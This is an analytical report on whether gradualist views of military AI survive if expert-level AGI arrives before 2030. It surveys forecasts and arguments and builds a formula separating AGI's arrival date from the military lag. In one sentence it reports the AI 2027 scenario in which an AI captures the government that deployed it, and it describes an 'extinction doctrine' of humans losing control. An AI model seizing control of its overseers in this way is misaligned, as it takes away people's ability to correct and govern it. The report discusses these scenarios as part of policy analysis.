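# Does defense gradualism about military AI hold if AGI arrives before 2030?

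## What defense gradualists claim and who disagrees

Defense gradualism is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) will change the military balance between great powers over many years. Gradualists argue that armed forces need time to buy a new technology, make it work in combat units, and build the weapons that use it. Their opponents hold the rapid-change view, that the first state with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change the military balance within months or a few years. Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, contrasted the two positions in the Council's interview *The AI Trilemma*. In the first, which he associates with the AI company Anthropic, the leader in frontier AI has at some point simply won. In the second, the best model on a laboratory's server "isn't the whole enchilada", because getting a model into use involves heavy friction, in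 an army as much as in a company.

### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ. Here, AGI means a system that does any cognitive task a person can do on a computer, at least as well as a human expert and at a usable cost. Such a system could design a missile and plan the factory for it, but people or robots would still have to build both. Superintelligence is a stronger assumption, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers often treat the two as the same. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, Ben Zweibelson uses both terms for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain, so his warnings about AGI are about what this report calls superintelligence.

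The military balance changes when one great power becomes able to win a conventional war against another that it could not have won before. This requires a much smaller lead than a decisive military advantage, which is a lead so large that a rival could not resist even with its nuclear weapons. The military lag is the time from when AGI first exists to when the military balance changes. Three kinds of work fill that time. Adoption is deciding to buy, authorize and distribute a technology within armed forces. Integration is making it work in combat units, with data links, testing, training, doctrine and command. Production is building the weapons, sensors, munitions and factories that the technology needs.

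### From a laboratory result to a large force

Gradualists argue that after a laboratory result, a military must still buy the technology, train a unit to use it, and expand from that unit to a large force.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging capabilities in the Biden administration's Defense Department, makes the clearest argument about adoption. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, an enabler with many uses rather than a single weapon such as a missile or a tank. Years later he told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that people who expect AGI to transform war tend to equate a technical breakthrough with government adoption, and that the history of military innovation is evidence against this. He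 worries that American companies will lead the world in AI while the government lags because of its bureaucracy, budgeting systems and the relations between the executive and Congress.

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) draw on the history of electricity to make an argument centered on integration. By their standard, an army that acquired one electric dynamo had not adopted electricity. (Their use of "adoption" includes much of what this report calls integration.) The benefits came through many separate uses, in communications, fortifications, transport and fire control, and took decades to spread across branches and divisions. They write that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s.

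Alex Weisiger, also a political scientist at Pennsylvania, observes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that firepower between equal opponents is now so heavy that no system survives for long on the battlefield. A military that used AGI well would still constantly use up drones and other platforms, and the rate at which production could replace them would limit what it could do.

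The total time depends on how the stages combine as well as how long each one lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army takes two years to authorize and buy a system, three to train units around it, and four to build it in quantity. The stages take nine years if they run one after another, and an AGI that cut the buying to a week would still leave seven. Armies overlap these stages, especially in wartime, and if the stages overlap completely, they take only as long as the slowest one, four years. An opponent of gradualism therefore has to show that every stage gets faster, because one slow stage is enough to delay the whole process.

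Some stages do shrink. In the same ChinaTalk interview, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, said that an average Ukrainian pilot steering a small attack drone through video goggles hits the target perhaps 15–20 percent of the time, and an elite one up to 70–75 percent. With drones that guide themselves over the last stretch, he reported, pilots exceed 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. This quick integration involved one weapon that the army already had in large numbers. Ding and Dafoe expect integration across an entire force, including its logistics, intelligence and command, to take decades.

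Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech argues for gradualism on different grounds. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he complained that much of the debate on military AI treats the nature of war as constant and considers only the adoption of automated weapons. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he adds that the judgment behind military decisions, meaning goals, values and norms, is as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age. He also puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero, though by AGI he means one system that exceeds people in all areas, a higher bar than the definition used here. His case therefore relies on AGI not arriving. Weisiger's does not, because he declines to say how likely AGI is and asks what it would do for the state that had it.

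### The rapid-change view

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known statement of the opposing view, the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* opens by claiming that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. An unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness* sets out his argument that trends in computing power, spending and algorithms point to AGI by about 2027. AGI would then speed up AI research, producing vastly superhuman systems roughly a year later. Those systems would accelerate every branch of science and technology, including weapons.

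Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote Aschenbrenner as writing that a lead of only months could be militarily decisive if AI research accelerates sharply, and that militaries without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents, because better sensors and targeting would improve missile defense and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

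*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story as a dated scenario and predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, summarizes how the delays disappear in one of its two endings. The United States government deploys the AI aggressively throughout the military because it performs superbly on tests and the country is racing China. The country then industrializes quickly, using robots that the AI directs. In this ending the AI has captured the government that deployed it, so the scenario is odd evidence that a state would enjoy the advantage, but it is still relevant as an account of how adoption and production might go fast.

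Both accounts address the gradualist chain. Competition is supposed to speed up adoption, and robots are supposed to speed up production. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. Much of the gradualist chain belongs in the second group. A person could expect AI research to race ahead to superintelligence and still expect factories to go up at an ordinary speed.

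The two sides also disagree about the danger of war. Alexander imagines that Chinese leaders might consider strikes on American data centers if everybody could see that America was on track to reach superintelligence three months before China. Weisiger argues that if policymakers understood how limited the first mover's advantage would be, they would have little reason to rush ahead in a secret race and no reason to launch a preventive attack.

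### Who stands where

Soldiers and strategists are not all gradualists, and AI researchers do not all expect upheaval. Allan Dafoe worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when he and Ding published their case for a transformation lasting decades. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion.

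James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, disagrees with the gradualists. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will entirely control military operations beyond 2030, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that any nation that keeps humans in the decision loop will lose. He pictures thousands of swarms, each made up of thousands of drones, with software agents reassigning them faster than any staff could follow. Officers' role would be to write a statement of the commander's intent, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, before the fighting starts.

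Lacey has two answers to people who raise bottlenecks. The first is that critics made the same objection to *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, whose timelines have so far proved remarkably accurate. But a good record of predicting when AI capabilities appear is little evidence of how quickly armies will field them. His second answer, about production, is stronger. Ukraine, with an economy 1/125 the size of America's, makes eight million drones a year, so he argues that American industry, "once geared for war", could make hundreds of millions without any help from AGI. Gearing up would itself take time, though, and that time is part of the delay gradualists expect.

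Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on AI's future into three doctrines. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and end up extinct or permanently disempowered. The replacement doctrine is a looser family of views in which AI takes over many human tasks but leaves the basic economic and geopolitical order intact, and gives no state a military technology that would let it prevail over all others.

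Aschenbrenner fits the dominance doctrine, and the paper names him as one of the clearer cases. *AI 2027* partly fits both the dominance and extinction doctrines, which differ more over whether anyone stays in control than over how fast events move. Most defense gradualists come closest to the replacement doctrine, but they fit it only loosely. Amadori and colleagues ask whether one actor could dominate the world, whereas the military balance changes if one great power could now win a war it would previously have failed to win. Someone who expects AGI to let the United States or China win a conventional war, with nuclear deterrence intact, does not clearly fit any of the three doctrines. The dominance doctrine also assumes superintelligence, so someone can accept that AGI will arrive before 2030 without accepting the doctrine's premise.

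### Pace and size

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from mixing claims about pace (how long the change takes) with claims about size (how large the advantage is once the change has happened). The table lists each author's views on both, and on when AGI will arrive.

| Author | Arrival of AGI | Pace of military change | Size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, to Schneider | Perhaps no single moment | Slowed by government adoption | Uncertain; may not rise in step with AI's capability |
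| Ding and Dafoe | Not part of the argument | Decades, perhaps until the 2050s | Potentially profound, above all for states with a strong industrial base in AI |
| Lindsay | Close to impossible | A long and complicated history continues | Limited, since judgment stays human |
| Weisiger | No view taken | Resupply sets one limit | Real, but smaller than most expect |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | About 2027 | Months to a few years | Decisive, even against nuclear weapons |
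| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superintelligence before 2030 | A few years at most | Overwhelming, though possibly in the AI's own hands |
| Lacey, Small Wars Journal | By 2035 even on cautious assumptions | Fast | Large, but perhaps not enough to end a war |

Ding and Dafoe think AI could transform military power as thoroughly as electricity did, but only slowly and late, and that the transformation could widen the lead of states that are already strong. Lacey takes nearly the opposite view. He expects machines to fight at superhuman speed from the start of a war, but he allows that the loser may refuse to accept defeat, or that attrition may exhaust the drones and missiles before either side wins decisively, returning the war to infantry combat.

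The same evidence can therefore affect gradualists' arguments very differently. If the Pentagon bought and fielded an AGI-run command system within a year, that would count against Ding and Dafoe's timetable. It would barely weaken Weisiger's case, because he argues that a well-prepared defense stays hard to break however clever the attacker is. By contrast, a breakthrough in sensing that exposed submarines to attack would weaken Weisiger's view that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, but it would leave open how many years a navy needs to build and deploy the sensors.

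If AGI arrives before 2030, the argument can no longer rely on Lindsay's forecast or on any other reassurance that assumed AGI was far away. The question is then what disagreement remains.

Answering that question starts with stating which AGI is meant, by what date and in whose hands, and separating its arrival date from the delay before militaries can use it. The second step is to find the gradualist claims that rest on the weaknesses of present AI, by replacing "AI" in each claim with "a system as capable as a human expert" and checking whether the reason given still supports it. The third is to assess how much advantage AGI would give against a capable opponent, and how fast adoption, integration and production would be with its help. These steps together show which gradualist claims stand, which weaken, and which assumed all along that AGI would arrive late.

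## Stating which AGI is meant, by what date and in whose hands

Two people can both assume that AGI arrives before 2030 and mean different things by it. Someone who pictures software that handles most office work will find that most gradualist arguments still hold, while someone who pictures a machine that plans better than any general staff will find that hardly any do. Their disagreement comes from how they read the condition rather than from evidence about armies, so its meaning needs to be settled first.

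### Three readings of AGI

Even authors in the same volume define AGI differently. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) without asking for a common definition. The editors report that most of the authors meant a system that can perform "valuable, important, or relevant tasks" at or above human level, across a general range and with some autonomy. This definition doesn't specify which tasks count. Misleading an enemy's air-defense commander, for example, is not a civilian job, so a system could meet a purely economic definition of AGI and still be useless for that task.

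Most definitions of AGI come close to one of three. The weakest is AI that does most computer-based work at the level of a skilled human. A stronger one is AI that matches human experts at every cognitive task. The strongest is superintelligence, which far exceeds the best human experts.

Labels don't reliably show which of these an author means. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this AGI in its title but has to infer what Anthropic meant, because the forecast could refer to the low end of a range of capability or something higher.

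The term "superintelligence" is no more precise. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported a warning from Meta's AI chief that superintelligence is arriving, and had to explain that he did not mean AI in general, which is how President Trump uses the word. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, applies the word to a single field. According to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, he said that AI systems are already in many ways superintelligent in mathematics but still fall short in aspects of common sense. A system that is superintelligent in this sense could fail to meet even the weakest definition of AGI.

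### What each reading gives an air campaign planner

Planning an air campaign is a fair test because nearly all of it happens on screens. Staff officers decide which targets matter, match each one to an aircraft and a weapon, schedule the tankers and jamming aircraft, and keep the flights out of each other's way. After the strikes, they judge the damage and write the next day's orders. In his interview with Schneider, Joshi called this kind of work decision support and said it was where to look for transformative uses of AI. He described systems already helping Ukraine that combine Russian phone records, satellite images and radio signals into one picture for commanders.

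AI that does most computer work at a skilled human's level would draft the daily orders, sort the images and work out the refueling schedule, but people would still have to do the remaining tasks. If the system could not reliably tell whether a radar that had gone silent was wrecked or just switched off, officers would have to judge every such case, and the next day's plan could be finished no faster than they worked. Turner calls today's capabilities "spiky", very strong in one area and limited in another, so the tasks left to people could be important ones.

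With expert-level AI, no task has to go back to a human because the AI can't do it, though a commander may still insist on signing the orders. A state with enough computing power could copy the software and run thousands of these planners at once, comparing hundreds of plans overnight and rewriting the chosen one as reports came in. When Horowitz described to Schneider how AGI might produce scientific breakthroughs, he compared it to 10,000 Einsteins who never get tired. For an air campaign, expert-level AI is closer to 10,000 experienced staff officers who know only what the sensors have picked up and have the same aircraft, tankers and missiles as before.

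Superintelligence adds judgment that no human planner has. It might find a weakness in an air-defense network that every human staff would miss, or design a deception that no human opponent could recognize. It might also invent sensors and weapons that, once built, change what planners have to work with. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, describes something of this kind in his lectures. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) warns that the world could soon have billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and are better than the best humans at almost everything. Expert-level AI could also be numerous and fast, but it would not be better than the best humans.

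This report uses "AGI" in the expert-level sense, which makes the best baseline. Under the weaker reading, a gradualist can always say the bottleneck is whatever the AI still cannot do, and the argument becomes one about forecasting AI again. Starting from superintelligence, an AI that can outplan and out-invent any human institution, would assume much of the rapid-change conclusion. Superintelligence may still come soon, perhaps within a year of AGI as Aschenbrenner expects, so it deserves separate analysis as a stronger condition that needs its own evidence.

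### Whether AGI will have a date

Horowitz doubts the premise. He told Schneider that people who expect AGI to transform war assume that a state either has it or lacks it, and that capabilities jump when it arrives. Capabilities might instead keep growing, with no particular day on which AGI appeared. He also thinks the definition of AGI keeps changing, because once a machine can do something, people call it programming. Given the field's history, he thinks people could still be arguing 15 years from now about whether AGI had arrived.

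Narayanan and Kapoor express the same doubt in the title of their essay, "AGI is not a milestone". Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organization SaferAI, says the term "AGI" made sense when AI systems only played chess or Go, but he thinks it means less now that they are fairly general. His comments appear in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a *Guardian* article.

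A smooth process can still have dated points. Temperatures rise gradually through the spring, but a meteorologist can name the first day above 25 degrees. Testers could similarly choose a set of jobs in advance, from tax law to air campaign planning, and have experts grade the work without knowing who did it. AGI would date from the first day a system matched the experts in every job at a price its users would pay. The date would be partly arbitrary, since a harder test would give a later one, but it would let people argue about what happens afterwards. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi takes this approach to AI self-improvement. He accepts that it has no exact start but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun.

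Such a test would be hard to run. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Governments might learn only afterward that AGI had arrived, or dispute for years whether it had.

The objection therefore matters, even though it does not make the condition meaningless. If progress is smooth, armies will probably have used systems just short of AGI before the test date, and part of the military change may already have happened. Smooth progress also weakens the case for a preventive strike. Horowitz argues that an attacker would have to believe that AGI is a finish line, that coming second is worthless, and that it knows what to hit and when. Gradual and disputed progress makes it harder to believe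 in the finish line or to time the attack. However, the objection does not support gradualists on pace, because continuous progress can also be very fast.

### What the forecasts predict

Much of the recent change in forecasts followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

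The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. In December 2025 it put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates for automated coding forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had moved them slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds that AI could replace human AI researchers before 2029, but all of them now think this will probably happen in 2027.

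The table lists these forecasts alongside several others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The website Metaculus pools its users' forecasts. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the November change of mood to Defense One's military readers.

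| Forecast | What would have to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, September 2025 | AI able to do most economically valuable tasks on a computer | By 2027 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | AI so useful for coding that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Forecasting Research, June 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts' median) or 2047 (superforecasters' median), if it comes before 2100 |
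| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Turner, in NDTV, October 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly within a year to 18 months |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
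| Experts quoted by Croxton, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Perhaps as soon as 2027 |

The dates run from 2027 to 2050, but much of that spread comes from forecasters answering different questions. Metaculus's two dates, both from the same month, differ by four years because their thresholds differ. Automated coding is not AGI, although thezvi expects AI that can take over AI research to lead quickly to AI that can do everything else. A median date has even odds on either side, whereas "as soon as" marks the early end of what somebody considers possible. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered months before METR's report, and the panel's medians apply only if AGI arrives this century.

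Only two of these forecasts are close to the baseline, and they differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have a median of 2050, while Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds before 2028. The definitions do not explain the gap. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that beats top experts, which is a higher bar than AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional, so if anything their date should be later.

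The early dates are open to doubt. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in messy real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. Expert opinion also changes quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that its host recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but that opinion swung back before he published it. Even thezvi, who takes the early dates seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half.

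AGI before 2030 is uncertain, but this evidence shows that the chance is too large for a defense ministry to ignore, since many of the ships and aircraft it orders now will still be in service decades later. A person who thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive that soon can still assume it will, to find out what would follow.

### Who holds the system

The military balance is between states, but companies are building the most capable AI. Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released, and The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the public ones. AGI could therefore exist for months before any army can use it, and perhaps before the government knows about it. Those months are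 part of the military lag, which starts when AGI first exists.

A government can obtain access to an AI system by contract. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Such a contract lets a state use a system on agreed terms, which may exclude some military purposes or the company's newest model. A state that trained its own AGI, or took control of the company, would face fewer restrictions.

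Several states might also get AGI within months of each other. One route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy much of what underpins the Pentagon's AI this way without breaking into its systems, because the underlying models are public. Another route is theft, which, unlike distillation, works on models that outsiders cannot query. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher if an American company built one in the near future, and might get the model itself.

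Estimates of how far the followers trail are rough. Speaking in conversation about one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Schneider put the delay at about three months, compared with three years for the hydrogen bomb. A more recent comparison uses the company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index at 58, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported about 46 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other downloadable models it listed. Index points do not convert neatly into months. The comparison also covers only released models, so the best system inside an American laboratory may be further ahead.

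The value of a short lead depends on how quickly each state adopts AI and how fast AI is improving. Suppose a rival gets AGI six months after the first state. If each state then needs three years to field new forces, the first has them to itself for only six months, and a rival that adopts AI faster could erase the lead. But if AI progresses at twice its old speed, six months brings as much improvement as a year used to, so even a short lead could mean a considerable gap in capability.

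The full condition is that by the end of 2029 a company in one great power has expert-level AGI, and that country's government can use it for military purposes. The condition leaves open how far behind the rival power is, so any argument that depends on a long lead has to justify that assumption.

### Granting AGI and arguing from superintelligence

The usual error in this debate is to secure agreement about AGI and then draw conclusions that need superintelligence. The switch can happen within a sentence, as in this invented passage:

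> Forecasters give even odds that AI will do all white-collar work by 2028. Such an AI will outwit any general staff. The first state to have it could therefore disarm its rival.

The argument's first sentence is about expert-level AI. The second is about superintelligence, because a system that only equals human experts will not reliably outwit a staff of those experts. The conclusion therefore uses the date forecast for AGI but depends on the abilities of superintelligence.

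Zweibelson says AGI is near, but he defines it as something well beyond expert-level AI, so forecasts of expert-level AI are not enough to support his claim. The preventive-strike scenario has a similar flaw. It requires only that one side be close to AGI, but Horowitz adds that the attacker would probably also have to expect AGI to cancel the attacker's own nuclear deterrent. AI that did the work of thousands of tireless staff officers and engineers would not by itself do that.

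An author can avoid the error by arguing for the step from AGI to superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner does, or by stating the stronger assumption openly. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, takes the second approach. It supposes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that each decade brings a century of progress. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what planners could have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The example states the tenfold acceleration at the start, so a reader can accept or reject it. A reader who grants expert-level AGI by 2030 could still reject it, because research on undersea sensors also takes ships, instruments and time at sea.

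## Separating when AGI arrives from how long its military use takes

A forecast that AI will have changed the military balance by a given year combines a forecast of when AGI arrives with one of how long the military lag lasts after that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar separation for society as a whole. It distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. According to the report, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different events.

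### The formula

Suppose the question is whether the balance will have changed by the end of 2035. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, armed forces have eight years to make use of it, and if it arrives at the end of 2033 they have two. For each possible arrival year, multiply the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that the lag fits into the time remaining. The sum of these products is the forecast. In symbols, for any year *Y*:

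P(balance changed by *Y*) = Σₜ P(*A* = *t*) × P(*L* ≤ *Y* − *t* | *A* = *t*)

*A* is the year in which AGI arrives, counted from the end of that year, and *L* is the lag in years. Σₜ sums over every arrival year *t* up to *Y*, and the vertical bar means "given that".

The formula counts only changes that follow AGI. A great power could also shift the balance by ordinary shipbuilding or with weaker AI, so a complete forecast would have to include that chance.

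AGI may also never change the military balance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if AI improved military power gradually, rival states could develop and spread their own systems and keep rough parity. The paper is about a decisive advantage, but parity would also prevent a smaller shift in the balance. Someone who sees a 15 percent chance of a changed balance within six years might therefore think that armies need 20 years to adopt AGI, or that the rival will always keep up. The estimate alone doesn't show whether they expect slow change or little change.

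### Four forecasts

This example uses invented figures to show how the formula works. AGI arrives at the end of either 2029 or 2045, and the question is still about the end of 2035. Arrival in 2045 is too late to count, so the sum is just the chance of early arrival times the chance that the lag is six years or less. The forecasters in the example put the chance of early arrival at either 0.6 or 0.1, and the chance of a lag of six years or less at either 0.70 or 0.15.

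| Chance that AGI arrives at the end of 2029 | Chance of a lag of six years or less | Forecast for the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.5% |

The 9% and 7% forecasters nearly agree about 2035, but for opposite reasons. The 9% forecaster thinks AGI will probably come early but armies will be slow to benefit. The 7% forecaster doubts that AGI is near but expects it to change the military balance quickly once it exists. If both assume AGI arrives at the end of 2029, the 9% forecaster's estimate rises only to 15%, while the 7% forecaster's rises to 70%.

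Assuming early arrival can also widen a disagreement between forecasters. The forecasters at 42% and 1.5% start 40.5 points apart. If both accept that AGI arrives in 2029, their forecasts become 70% and 15%, which are 55 points apart, and that whole difference is about how long military use takes after AGI arrives.

How much of the original 40.5-point difference comes from arrival and how much from the lag depends on the order of the calculation. If we first lower the 42% forecaster's chance of early arrival, the forecast falls by 35 points to 7%, and lowering the chance of a short lag then removes another 5.5 points. If we lower the chance of a short lag first, the forecast falls by 33 points to 9%, and lowering the chance of early arrival then removes another 7.5 points. The order matters because once one factor is small, reducing the other can lower the forecast by only a few more points.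 Averaging the two orders gives 21.25 points for arrival and 19.25 for the lag, but averaging is just a convention. A claim that the dispute over military AI is "mostly about timelines" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies what is held fixed.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about when AI systems, with robots, mines and factories, could keep themselves going without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20. They disagree mostly about how long it would take to get from capable software to enough capable machines. According to Cotra, Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years. But Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to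 go from a working prototype of a humanlike robot to hundreds of millions of reliable ones.

### Whether early arrival changes the lag

In the example, 0.70 and 0.15 are the chances of a short lag given that AGI arrives in 2029. A forecaster could reasonably give different numbers if it arrived in 2045, because armed forces would have different equipment and experience by then, and because the arrival date is evidence about how fast AI will keep improving.

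The lag would be longer after an early arrival, partly because there would be fewer robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years, averaged across types, and that it can't rise much above this trend until new factories open. If the trend continued, factories would make about 40 times as many robots a year in 2045 as in 2029. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI will let a state make weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals. They limit this point to the short term, which is the period that matters if AGI comes before 2030.

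If AGI arrives early, it would also have less prepared data to learn from. Lee observes that running a chip factory takes knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, or that a generally intelligent system could learn it by trial and error. The first possibility requires time before AGI arrives. An air force that had spent 15 years recording how its mechanics diagnose engine faults would have much more data to give an AGI than one that had just started.

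How long military use takes also depends on how much practice governments have had with AI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Governments have adopted little AI in the 2027 case, but by 2035 they have had a decade to get used to it and are probably better equipped to integrate more advanced systems.

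Forethought also gives the main argument on the other side, that early arrival probably means faster progress afterwards. If each improvement in AI is cheap and easy to find, AGI comes sooner and so do the systems that follow it. AI can also speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software is the quickest of these to improve and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff (the period of rapid improvement after AI reaches roughly human level) would probably rely on it. Cotra likewise writes, in a footnote to a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that a slower takeoff probably goes with a later start.

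*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as arguing that AGI arriving soon would make a slow takeoff more likely, not less, because there would be less "compute overhang", meaning computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. The post, which sets out the case without fully endorsing it, adds that a handful of Western laboratories could agree to slow down more easily than the larger and more varied group that might exist later. The argument about computing power works only if developers are already using most of what they could get. If they could still multiply their spending when AGI arrived, they would have plenty of room to accelerate. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that when investment has not peaked before takeoff, investing more makes the takeoff significantly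 faster. The speed of progress after AGI therefore depends partly on why it came early, and if the cause was a surge of spending that could still continue, rapid progress would be more likely.

Another variation on the example shows how much the dependence between arrival date and lag can matter. In it, three forecasters each give early arrival a 60 percent chance and, averaged over both arrival dates, give a lag of six years or less a 40 percent chance. They disagree only about how the lag varies with the arrival date.

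| View of early arrival | Short lag if AGI arrives in 2029 | Short lag if AGI arrives in 2045 | Forecast for the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no difference to the lag | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Lengthens the lag | 25% | 62.5% | 15% |
| Shortens the lag | 55% | 17.5% | 33% |

A person who estimates the lag without considering when AGI arrives, then multiplies by the chance of early arrival, gets 24% whatever they believe about robots or takeoff. To use the formula correctly, they have to estimate the lag for the armed forces and industry of 2029. This also applies to someone who thinks early AGI is unlikely. If it arrives early anyway, AI progress will have been faster than they expected, and their estimate of the lag should take that into account.

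If expert-level AGI arrives before 2030, the case for a longer lag looks stronger over the first few years. Shortages of robots, data and practice would exist from the start, whereas faster AI progress would help mainly with research and design until new factories opened. Over a longer period, the effect could reverse. *The industrial explosion* estimates that fully automated robot factories could copy themselves about once a year, and AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates a similar doubling time for the physical output of a fully automated economy. If robot output doubled every year, it would make up a fortyfold shortfall in a little over five years. But both estimates assume that automation is already complete, and the years needed to complete it are part of the lag.

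### Estimating the lag by stages

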